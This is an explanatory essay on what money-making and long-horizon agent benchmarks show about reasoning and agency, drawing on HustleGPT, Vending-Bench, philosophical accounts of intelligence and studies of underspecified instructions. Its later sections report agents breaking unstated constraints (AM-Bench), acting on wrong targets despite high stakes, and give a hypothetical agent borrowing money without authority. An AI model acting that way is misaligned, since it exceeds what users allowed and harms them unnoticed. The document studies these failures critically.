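# Does success at a goal like "make me money" show reasoning or agency? What long-horizon agent benchmarks measure

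## The proposal to test an AI by asking it to make money

The modern Turing test is a proposal to judge an AI system by whether it can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed it while running the start-up Inflection AI, and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) would instruct the system to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". Other tests now also give a system a budget, a goal such as earning a profit, and little else. One of them, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, uses real money.

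The name comes from a test that the computer scientist Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a human judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and guesses whether the partner is a person or a machine. If the judge could not tell, Turing argued, the machine could count as intelligent. People disagree about when a machine first passed. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* gives the year as 2014 and the program as Eugene Goostman. Suleyman wrote in 2023 that language models were "on the cusp of acing it", and Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reported on two models that had convinced people they were human. The dates probably differ so much partly because Turing left the choice of judges and the length of the conversation to whoever organises the test.

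Suleyman objected that passing the Turing test doesn't show what a system can achieve in the world or how it will affect society. He went further in remarks to Bloomberg, which Fortune repeated, saying that the test gives no information about what a system can "do or understand", or about whether it can plan over long periods, which he called key to human intelligence. But *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) defends testing through conversation. It accepts that current models pass the traditional version and argues for a harder one, because a well-designed conversation would still require human-level ability across many kinds of task.

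In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could already write a plan and some advertising copy, but to make the million a system would also have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. People could still approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. Suleyman called a system's ability to do this work "artificial capable intelligence" (ACI) and placed it between the AI of the day and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. He thought systems still lacked "hierarchical planning", which combines goals and subgoals into one process, as well as reliable memory and current data on things like components and logistics. He also wanted a discussion, and likely a pause, before anyone released such a system, so he did not want anyone to run the test straight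 away.

He has since repeated the idea in looser words. "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" he asked on X in January 2026. Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* quotes the post, and Agarwal (2026) covered it on 6 January in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. This version adds the word "legally" and drops the retail platform and the deadline. In Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, Suleyman describes the test simply as a tenfold return on investment. A month later, the test again included a product, according to the summary of a Financial Times interview in Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026). In that version, the AI has to invent something, build a business around it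 and market it.

Suleyman's forecasts have also changed. In July 2023, he thought a system that could pass the test might be as little as two years away. At Davos in January 2024, according to *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*, he predicted that AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years, an easier task than multiplying its money by ten. By February 2026, according to Stellar Moments, he expected models to pass the test within the year.

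The missing deadline changes the test a lot. Growing tenfold in six months requires growth of about 47% a month, which very few businesses achieve. With no deadline, $100,000 left in a fund that earns a steady 7% a year becomes $1 million in 34 years without any further decisions.

### HustleGPT

A designer named Jackson Greathouse Fall tried a smaller version of the idea four months before Suleyman published his. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100 and one goal, to make "as much money as possible in the shortest time possible" without doing anything illegal. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they're using it* (Mollman, 2023) gives the whole prompt, which also ruled out manual labour. Fall added the legal limit after ChatGPT refused his first request, which was to play a ruthless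 robot with no moral compass.

GPT-4 could only produce text, so a person had to do everything else. Fall (2023) announced on Twitter that he would be the model's "human liaison" and buy anything it told him to. Its instructions were to set up a website about eco-friendly products that would earn commission when readers bought through its links. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* lists the first costs as $8.16 for the web address, $29 for hosting and $40 for advertisements.

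A month in, the project had $130 in revenue on $77 of spending. Mercury's *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023), based on an interview with Fall, reports that most of the revenue came from promoted tweets about the project and none from sales. Strangers also bought a share of the business. Mercury reports that this raised $1,378.84 in a single day, while The Hustle repeats Fall's claim of about $7,800 after four days and adds that the money probably would not have come without the hype on Twitter. The website had one blog post and a lot of placeholder text.

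So the cash total largely measured how much people enjoyed the story. Fall himself decided to tell it in public, and his following grew from under 4,000 to more than 96,000 within weeks. He told Mercury that it had also helped to know which basic questions to ask about starting a business. To isolate GPT-4's contribution, someone would have had to follow the same advice without posting about it, or post the same thread with advice from a library book, and compare how much money came in. In a news article, ACS, Australia's professional society for computing, connected the episode to Suleyman's test and judged that HustleGPT had done only the strategy and the copy, the part Suleyman considered too easy.

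### Doing the job and showing an ability

Whether a system can do a job is a separate question from whether doing the job shows reasoning or agency, and it is easy to mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the second. Reasoning here roughly means drawing conclusions from information and using them to choose what to do. Agency means pursuing a goal through one's own choices and adjusting them as circumstances change.

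In 2023 Suleyman asked only a practical question, writing that he did not want to know whether the machine was "intelligent as such". Yet he named his test after the Turing test, which he had faulted for revealing nothing about understanding or planning. Journalists understandably concluded that the new test measured more than practical ability. Fortune wrote that it would require the strategy and reasoning skills that make human intelligence unique, and Metatrends presented it as a measure of agency.

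Hackaday, a website for hardware hobbyists, argued that the test proves little whether an AI passes or fails. Most people are intelligent but could not turn $100,000 into $1 million, while a spreadsheet script that picked mutual funds might manage it given enough time, without being intelligent. The script example works only if there is no deadline. The script would fail within the "few months" that the original wording allowed, which makes that wording a better test than the one Suleyman posted in 2026.

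Diamandis thinks an AI has already passed the test. His example in Metatrends is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey released on X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, it promoted a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, many people bought the coin, and the value of the chatbot's wallet rose above $1 million. That arguably satisfies the one-line version of the test, but it falls far short of the 2023 version because it involved no product, manufacturer or contract. It also has the same weakness as HustleGPT, since the money came from people who enjoyed the story, and a single windfall may be luck.

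A shopkeeper who just wants full shelves needs to answer only the first question, but anyone who wants to predict how the same system will handle a different job or a bad week also needs to answer the second.

### The parts of an agent benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing systems, in this case agents. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing a tool or an action, seeing the result, and choosing again. In Fall's experiment, GPT-4 was at best partly an agent, because Fall carried out the actions and typed in the results.

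Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published part of an instruction used to test whether an agent can keep a small shop stocked. In it, the agent owns a vending machine and must make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Each slot in the machine holds about 10 of a product, and the storeroom holds about 30. The business goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. People from Andon Labs do physical work such as restocking for an hourly fee.

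The environment is everything the agent's actions affect, including shelves, suppliers, customers and the bank account. It can be real or simulated. The harness is the software that connects the model to the environment and supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and limits. For example, the model might call a tool that counts stock, and the harness returns a count of four bottles of water. The model writes an order for twenty more, the harness emails it to a supplier, and the supplier replies with a price. The model pays, notes the delivery date, and on that day books a worker to fill the shelf. If the harness has nowhere to keep notes, the same model may forget the order and place it again, so a result reflects both the model and the harness.

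A run is one complete attempt, from the start to the final score. Two runs of the same agent can end differently because the model's output and the customers' purchases can vary, so testers usually average several runs. The grader is the program, model or person that judges whether, or how well, the agent did the task. The score is that judgment, given as a number or as pass or fail.

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Suppose the shop starts with $500 and pays $2 a day in rent, and the agent has $520 after thirty days. A null policy, which does nothing, would have left $440, so the agent did better than inaction. A rule-based baseline is a fixed program with no language model, such as one that orders ten bottles whenever fewer than three remain. If that program ends the month with $610, the agent's $520 looks much less impressive. A skilled person running the same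 shop would provide a third comparison.

Setting the two money-making challenges of 2023 beside the shop shows how much they left open.

| Part | Restocking a shop | Modern Turing test (2023 wording) | HustleGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Keep the shop stocked and make a profit | Make $1 million from $100,000 | Turn $100 into as much as possible, fast and legally |
| Environment | Simulated suppliers and customers | A real retail web platform | The real web, including Twitter |
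| Harness | Email, stock count, notes, spending limit | Open, with people to approve steps and sign | A chat window and Fall |
| Run | Thirty days, several times over | A few months, number of attempts open | One attempt, sidelined after four weeks |
| Grader | A program that reads the bank balance | Open | Fall's own reports |
| Score | Final balance | Pass or fail at $1 million | Cash total |
| Baseline | Null policy, reorder rule, skilled person | None | None |

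The shop can also pose two quite different tasks. One, "Put ten bottles in every slot by Friday", ends in a deliverable. On Friday the grader checks whether every slot has ten bottles, and an eleventh earns nothing. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, has proposed an alternative to Suleyman's test that uses work tasks. In his Turing-AGI Test, described in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, a computer does work that a remote employee might do, and passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

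The goal "Run the shop for a year and make as much as you can" sets no amount at which the agent is finished. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent pursues a goal of this type by running a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the bank balance on the last day. The headline figure is the average of five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. A program can grade a run just by reading the balance, but the grade is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of every good and bad decision of the year. Earlier decisions also affect later ones, since an order that cost too much in March leaves less to spend in April.

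That second shop task has an open-ended goal, which means it has no fixed method and no single correct end state. It is also a long-horizon task, which means it takes many dependent steps, with early choices affecting later ones. Tasks often have both properties, but they can have just one. Building a large piece of software to an exact specification takes many dependent steps, but a grader can still check the result. Choosing the price of one bottle to earn as much as possible from the next customer is open-ended and takes only a minute. Suleyman's test compares a running total with a fixed threshold, so an agent that reached $950,000 would fail, as would one that went bankrupt in the first week.

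A bank balance can be exact to the cent and still be a poor measure of an agent's ability. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If a teacher reads a spelling test aloud over a bad phone line, the marks depend partly on hearing. Similarly, if a faulty email tool loses half the agent's orders, the final balance doesn't measure planning well, even though it records the money correctly.

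A high average balance over many runs is very direct evidence that an agent can run this particular simulated shop, but it is weak evidence that the agent reasons about supply and demand until someone has ruled out other ways of earning it. For example, a tester could double the water supplier's price halfway through the year and watch whether the agent looks for another supplier or keeps placing the same order.

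## What success can show about reasoning and agency

One common definition of reasoning is drawing conclusions by steps that respond to evidence. For example, an agent might look for another supplier when the price of water doubles. An agent can reason in this sense and still reach wrong conclusions or go bankrupt, but its conclusions would have to be different if the evidence were different. A final balance can't show whether they would be, because it records only what happened with the evidence the agent got.

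Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a paper on how to define intelligence for machines, describes a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to always guess "one", which earns an average of 50 cents a toss. Suppose one program always guesses "one", while another counts the results and guesses whatever has come up most often. With fair coins, the two soon earn the same, so their winnings don't show which one can adapt. If someone swaps in coins that land heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of tosses and one head in only 18%. The fixed program now earns an average of 18 cents a toss, and the counting program earns about 81 cents once it has seen enough tosses.

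### Reasoning and bought skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. He argued that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, and its score then doesn't show how well it would handle other tasks. So skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task consists of learning a broad range of new tasks. We tend to miss this because skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, whereas a chess program may have got its skill from its programmers.

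Suppose two agents each end a year in the vending shop with $2,000. One practised on 10,000 simulated years of the same shop, and the other had never come across a vending machine. By Chollet's definition, the second agent is much more intelligent. This definition is hard to apply to a language model because a tester would need to know how much the training data covered wholesale prices and business advice, and to measure how quickly the model's decisions improved. Chollet did accept that task performance is the right measure when the user only wants the task done, as with a shopkeeper who wants full shelves.

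Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning has critics. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet applied his definition by designing the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, leaves players to work out the rules. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark could end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. For the narrower question of whether an agent reasons, the definition based on evidence is probably better, since a chess master who took thirty years to learn the game still reasons while playing it.

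### Could a lookup table run the shop?

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, by which he meant roughly that it has thought or reason. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible, and a machine that uses this list to converse with a judge. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with that sentence and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that starts with all three lines and types the fourth. The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

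Block also describes a man who seems brilliant because he plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. His good moves are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He extends the argument from typed sentences to everything a robot could sense and do, so it also applies to running a shop. A table that listed a good order to place for every possible history of sales, prices and emails would make money without any reasoning about them.

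The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Block himself discussed an estimate of 10^1500 conversations for a single hour, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. Speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a volume far smaller than a proton), would run out after about 37 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times older, and so larger, would add less than a second. If the machine also can't fetch answers faster than light, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. With a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a store one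 mile in radius would last less than six seconds. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the general point that the resources a lookup table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginary counterexample can refute such a claim. He added that anyone who rules out the machine because it searches an impossibly large table has already agreed that the internal process matters. Shieber (2006) proposed a slightly weaker standard, in which behaviour is statistical rather than logical proof of intelligence. Block seems right about the concept of intelligence, but Shieber's reply works for testing an agent, which requires only statistical proof.

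The argument that a lookup table would be too large is even stronger for an open world than for a conversation. Suppose that only ten different things could happen in the shop each day. A year would then have 10^365 possible histories, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. But if the simulator replays the same year in every run, whatever the agent does, the table shrinks to one list of 365 daily orders. A short rule can also cover far more histories than any table could. Block described a smaller machine that would combine a few stored conversations with tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines that picked out words like "father" and replied with stock questions. In CEO-Bench, a simulated business, a fixed program earned more than every language model. So even where a table would be too large, a good reorder rule could still succeed,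 and a tester has to run one for comparison.

### What counts as agency

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, so it leaves open whether the system has agency. Accounts of agency range from those a well-managed shop could satisfy fairly easily to those no single benchmark run can satisfy.

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional strategy" for predicting what a system will do. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He held that if this strategy predicts the system's behaviour reliably and in great detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires. In his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he added that this is true "whatever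 its innards", which puts him almost directly opposite Block.

Dennett's standard requires more than a correct prediction. He considered a lectern that supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the world and therefore stays put. The prediction comes true, but everyone already knew the lectern would stay where it was, so the beliefs and desires add nothing. A profit by itself is similarly weak evidence of beliefs and desires. An observer would have to read the agent's inbox and stock count and predict, for example, that it will reorder water before a hot weekend or turn down a more expensive supplier. These predictions would have to be more accurate than a simple guess such as "the same order as last week". They needn't cover every detail. Dennett admitted that attributing beliefs and desires doesn't let an observer predict a stock trader's exact trades, though the observer may be able to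 predict that the trader won't buy utilities today. He also imagined improving a thermostat until it could choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer, which would make it quite similar to a shop agent. He thought such additions would gradually make it reasonable to credit the device with beliefs about heat and the room.

Legg and Hutter were more interested in range. They boiled down many earlier definitions to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula:

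Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within that scale. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion.

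A profitable shop supplies one small term in this infinite sum. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion but scores very low on the measure because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter also describe an elaborate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Success there shows nothing about the agent, so a tester needs to know what a null policy earns. Nobody can calculate the total, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this reason for favouring simple ones. A tester can use the idea without the weights by running the same agent in ten quite different businesses.

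*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit passes this causal test because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe also achieves an optimal result, but it fails the test because its size would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

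Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It ends up on the side it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and on the left with probability 10%. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenters swap the cheese probabilities and let the mouse find out, an agent will switch to the left. A mouse that always goes right will keep doing so, even though it got just as much cheese before the change. One profitable run, like the mouse's record before the change, fits both an agent and a lucky habit, so the tester has to change something to tell them apart.

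By this test, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards good actions), because the policy stays frozen once training ends. A language model's weights also usually stay fixed during a run, but the agent can still switch suppliers when it reads that one has raised its prices. People could describe this as either a change of policy or a fixed policy responding to a new input.

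Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this choice is unavoidable. Following earlier work in philosophy and biology, they say that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have that goal, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't give a formal proof.

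HustleGPT shows how much it can matter where we draw the agent's boundary. GPT-4 did nothing on the web by itself but ran a website together with Fall, and much of the agency was then his. Some verdicts are still better than others. Dennett said that people are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional strategy, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Before the run, a tester can likewise decide where the boundary lies and which changes in behaviour will count, and then find out whether the agent makes them.

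### How often luck passes the test

In all of these accounts, the profit comes from something about the agent, but it may have come from luck. For example, a gambler might start with $100,000 and make only fair bets, which neither gain nor lose money on average. The gambler stops at zero or $1 million and never places a bet that could bring the total above $1 million.

Because each bet is fair, the average final amount across many such gamblers must equal the starting amount. If p is the probability of reaching $1 million, then p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $100,000, so p = 1/10, regardless of the size and order of the bets. Out of 1,000 gamblers, about 100 would turn $100,000 into $1 million, and many of them could probably explain their strategy afterwards. Fewer would succeed at a real casino, because it takes a cut.

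Suppose 1,000 agents take the one-line version of Suleyman's test. Say 200 are skilled and pass half the time, while the other 800 do no better than the gambler. The agents that pass start again with a fresh $100,000.

| Passes in a row | Skilled agents left | Lucky agents left | Chance that a remaining agent is skilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| 2 | 50 | 8 | 86% |
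| 3 | 25 | about 1 | 97% |

Each pass multiplies the odds that an agent is skilled by five, because a skilled agent is five times as likely to pass as one relying on luck. After one pass, the probability of skill is only slightly above 50%. That probability also depends heavily on the share of agents that were skilled to begin with. If only 20 of the 1,000 agents were skilled, a single pass would raise the probability from 2% to about 9%.

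The calculation also assumes independent runs. Two runs that made money from the same cryptocurrency boom count more like one run than two, and so do two runs of a simulator with the same sequence of customers. Truth Terminal's fortune came from one coin, so it counts as one pass at most.

Several modest gains can be much better evidence of skill than one large gain. The fair gambler doubles $100,000 half the time, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so in all ten of ten separate runs. A skilled agent that doubles its money 80% of the time has about an 11% chance. Ten doublings therefore multiply the odds of skill by about 110, compared with five for the single tenfold gain. The total profit is similar, at $1 million for the ten doublings and $900,000 for passing Suleyman's test once.

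But in this calculation, "skill" only means a higher chance of passing. Repeated runs can rule out the gambler, but the counting program, the agent with 10,000 years of practice, and a good reorder rule could all pass repeatedly. To tell these three apart, we need evidence of how they made the money.

### What failure shows

An agent can also reason well and still fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note, so a sensible player learns within a few rounds to say "Yes". But the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who answers "Yes" in round 13. A player who misses the pattern might say "No" in that round and survive by what Legg and Hutter call "dumb luck". They conclude that intelligence lies in choosing the actions most likely to succeed given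 what the agent knows, even when those actions turn out badly.

Failing Suleyman's test is therefore weak evidence against skill and even weaker evidence against reasoning. With the same illustrative numbers, 100 of the 200 skilled agents and 720 of the 800 others fail, so one failure lowers the probability of skill only from 20% to about 12%. Hackaday pointed out that most people would fail too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. A critic who takes a failed attempt at $1 million as proof that an AI can't think is comparing it with a rare and perhaps lucky entrepreneur.

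Psychologists interpret such failures by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does (Firestone, 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float without support, as if surprised. They apparently have the knowledge but lack the motor control to act on it. Removing an obstacle to performance can also suggest that competence is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which makes it much more likely that he lacked the competence for language and not just the right vocal tract.

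Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. His evidence comes mainly from image recognition. One program labelled a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle, but it had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People made to choose from such labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. Other differences remained, such as in judging whether two shapes were the same, which is easy for people. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at this task, and neither poor eyesight nor a lack of suitable labels explained the gap.

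A fair human comparison for the shop would give a person the same emails and stock counts as the agent and forbid visits to the machine. If the agent keeps ordering the same bottles twice, a tester could add a reliable list of open orders to the harness. If the double orders then stop, the problem was probably memory. If they continue with the list in the model's context, the failure looks more like a lack of competence. Without a check like this, a tester could excuse any failure as a "performance constraint". The distinction is little help to a shopkeeper who can't change the harness, because the duplicate bottles cost the same either way.

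### Evidence from the process

A year in the shop produces one final balance but hundreds of orders, notes and price changes. Getting evidence from these records therefore usually takes fewer resources than doing more runs, provided the tester decides in advance what to look for.

One possible sign of reasoning is that an agent changes its plan when the evidence changes. If the agent writes that it is ordering extra water because of a coming heatwave, a tester can restart the run from that point with a forecast of cold weather. If the order stays the same, the heatwave probably wasn't the reason for it. The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as the supplier's logo. If the agent rewrites its plan after that change, it is responding to input that isn't evidence about how much water to order.

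Forecasts are harder to fake after the fact. Dennett remarked that astrologers' successes come from luck or from predictions vague enough to fit almost any outcome, so an agent's forecasts need a number and a date. A program can check a forecast like "Raising the price of water to $2.50 will cut sales by about a fifth next week." Suppose a skilled agent gets such forecasts right 70% of the time and a guesser 20% of the time. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds that the agent is skilled by 3.5, and four independent ones from a single run multiply them by about 150. Forecasts about the effects of the agent's own actions are especially useful. They show much more than a forecast that water will sell better in July than in January, because they test whether the agent has worked out what its choices do, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues test for.

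The tester can also change the shop. Legg and Hutter observed that Garry Kasparov, the chess champion Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. A changed shop might sell umbrellas instead of drinks, have suppliers who bargain differently, or lose half its customers in August. The agent will probably do worse at first, and the number of weeks it needs to recover is a rough measure of Chollet's learning efficiency. The rule-based baseline should face the same changes. Suppose the agent and the baseline each earn $2,000 in the original shop, but in the changed shop the agent earns $1,900 and the baseline earns $300. That result would be better evidence of reasoning than a $20,000 profit in the original shop.

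## When an agent should ask the user a question

People who tell an agent to "make me money" usually leave out how much they want, by when, how much they can afford to lose, what the agent may spend, and which legal or ethical limits apply. In their 2023 challenges, Suleyman gave an amount and a rough deadline, and Fall gave a budget and ruled out anything illegal. Neither mentioned risk, so an agent could have risked the whole budget on one product without breaking its instructions.

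Every instruction leaves something out, but an instruction is underspecified only when it leaves out information that the agent needs to choose the right action. For example, "Make me money" leaves out whether the $5,000 in the account is spare cash or next year's rent, which matters for many plans. It also leaves out the colour of the shop's sign, but few plans depend on that.

### Facts, preferences and permission

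An agent may lack a fact, a preference or permission. It can often look up a fact, such as what a wholesaler charges for water, so asking the user about it wastes their time. It can't look up how much risk the user is comfortable with, so it has to ask, or infer it from what the user has said and done. When the agent needs permission, even a correct inference may not be enough. An agent that borrows $3,000 in the user's name without asking has acted without authority, even if the user would have said yes.

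In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested gaps that roughly match these three. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting a directory's permissions, and removed or blurred information about the goal, the context or the constraints. They ran five models in four harnesses, three times on each version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and followed the constraints in the complete version of the task.

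| Information missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents usually didn't finish when the goal was missing, which a user would notice. With the constraints missing, they finished as often as usual but almost always broke a rule, which a user might not notice for weeks. A score of zero is harsh, because nobody had told the agents about the rules they broke. Whether they should have asked depends on how obviously sensitive the action was, which probably varied by task.

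Scores with a missing goal are also low partly because the test gave no reply to agents that stopped to ask a question. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore estimated the success rates if every agent that asked had received the full instructions and then done as well as it did on the complete version. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% with a missing goal, but only from 0% to 3.2% with missing constraints, mainly because the agents rarely asked about constraints. An agent can carry on working when a constraint is missing, so it has less reason to ask than when a missing goal stops the work.

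### What a question is worth

An agent shouldn't ask about everything it doesn't know, because questions take up the user's time and delay the work. It should ask when the expected gain from learning the answer before acting, called the value of information, outweighs those drawbacks.

Suppose an agent can follow a safe plan or a risky plan, and it thinks there is a 60% chance the user wants safety and a 40% chance the user accepts risk. The numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to the user, in any unit that can also measure the inconvenience of being asked a question.

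| | User wants safety (60%) | User accepts risk (40%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe plan | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Risky plan | −10 | 20 | 2 |
| Ask, then choose | 10 | 20 | 14, less the cost of asking |

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is the safe plan, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average. The risky plan is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = 2. If the agent asks first, it can give each type of user the plan that suits them, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 before subtracting the burden of the question. The answer is therefore worth 14 − 6.8 = 7.2, and the agent should ask if the burden is smaller than that.

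The value drops quickly as the agent becomes more confident. If it were 95% sure that the user wanted safety, the answer would be worth only 0.9. The value peaks at about 9.5 when the chance that the user wants safety is about 47%, because the two plans then look equally good. A question is worth nothing if its answer could not change the plan, however uncertain the agent is about the answer.

Users can also be wrong about themselves. If the user's answer is right only 90% of the time, asking yields an average of 12.08, and the question is worth 5.28 instead of 7.2. This matters for an instruction like "make me money" because many people overestimate how calmly they would watch their savings fall.

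The rule also implies that agents should ask more when more is at stake. If every outcome in the table were a hundred times larger, the answer would be worth 720, but the user would take no longer to type it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave five coding agents vague instructions for running and maintaining software systems, and varied how clear the request was, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Vague targets often led agents to act on the wrong thing. Signs that a mistake would be very damaging had only a weak effect on their behaviour, whereas an agent that followed the rule would have become much more cautious.

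Instead of asking, an agent can state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write long answers, sorts their responses to vague requests into asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing the missing information. Stating an assumption works well for a written answer, because the reader can spot a wrong guess and ask for a new version. It helps much less when the agent orders 500 bottles that the supplier won't take back. A question is also less valuable when the agent can learn the answer by trying something small first.

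### Finding the missing piece

Testing whether a model can find the right question requires problems that have one. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) builds them from logic, planning and school mathematics. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many she has now. If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, then y = x₀ − x₁ and x₁ = 1. The problem is underspecified because these equations don't determine y. The right question is about x₀, since knowing it would determine y. Asking about x₁ would be useless because the user has already given it.

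Each underspecified problem in QuestBench lacks one such value, and the model picks a question from a list that can include "No questions needed", which was the right choice in some of the planning problems. The best models of the time chose correctly on more than 90% of the school mathematics problems, but on only about 50% of the logic problems and 47% of the planning problems. A simple program that searched up to ten steps deep got 99.8% on logic and 94% on planning. An ordinary search could therefore usually find the right question, but the models weren't carrying one out reliably.

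Li, Kim and Wang also checked whether the models found the underlying problems too hard. They kept only the problems that a model could solve when given the missing information. Accuracy at choosing the right question then improved on planning problems but hardly changed on logic problems. One of Google's Gemini models passed the filter on every logic problem but chose the right question only 37% of the time. This suggests that asking and solving are partly separate skills. But the filter was loose for logic, since the answers were true or false and one correct answer was enough to keep a problem.

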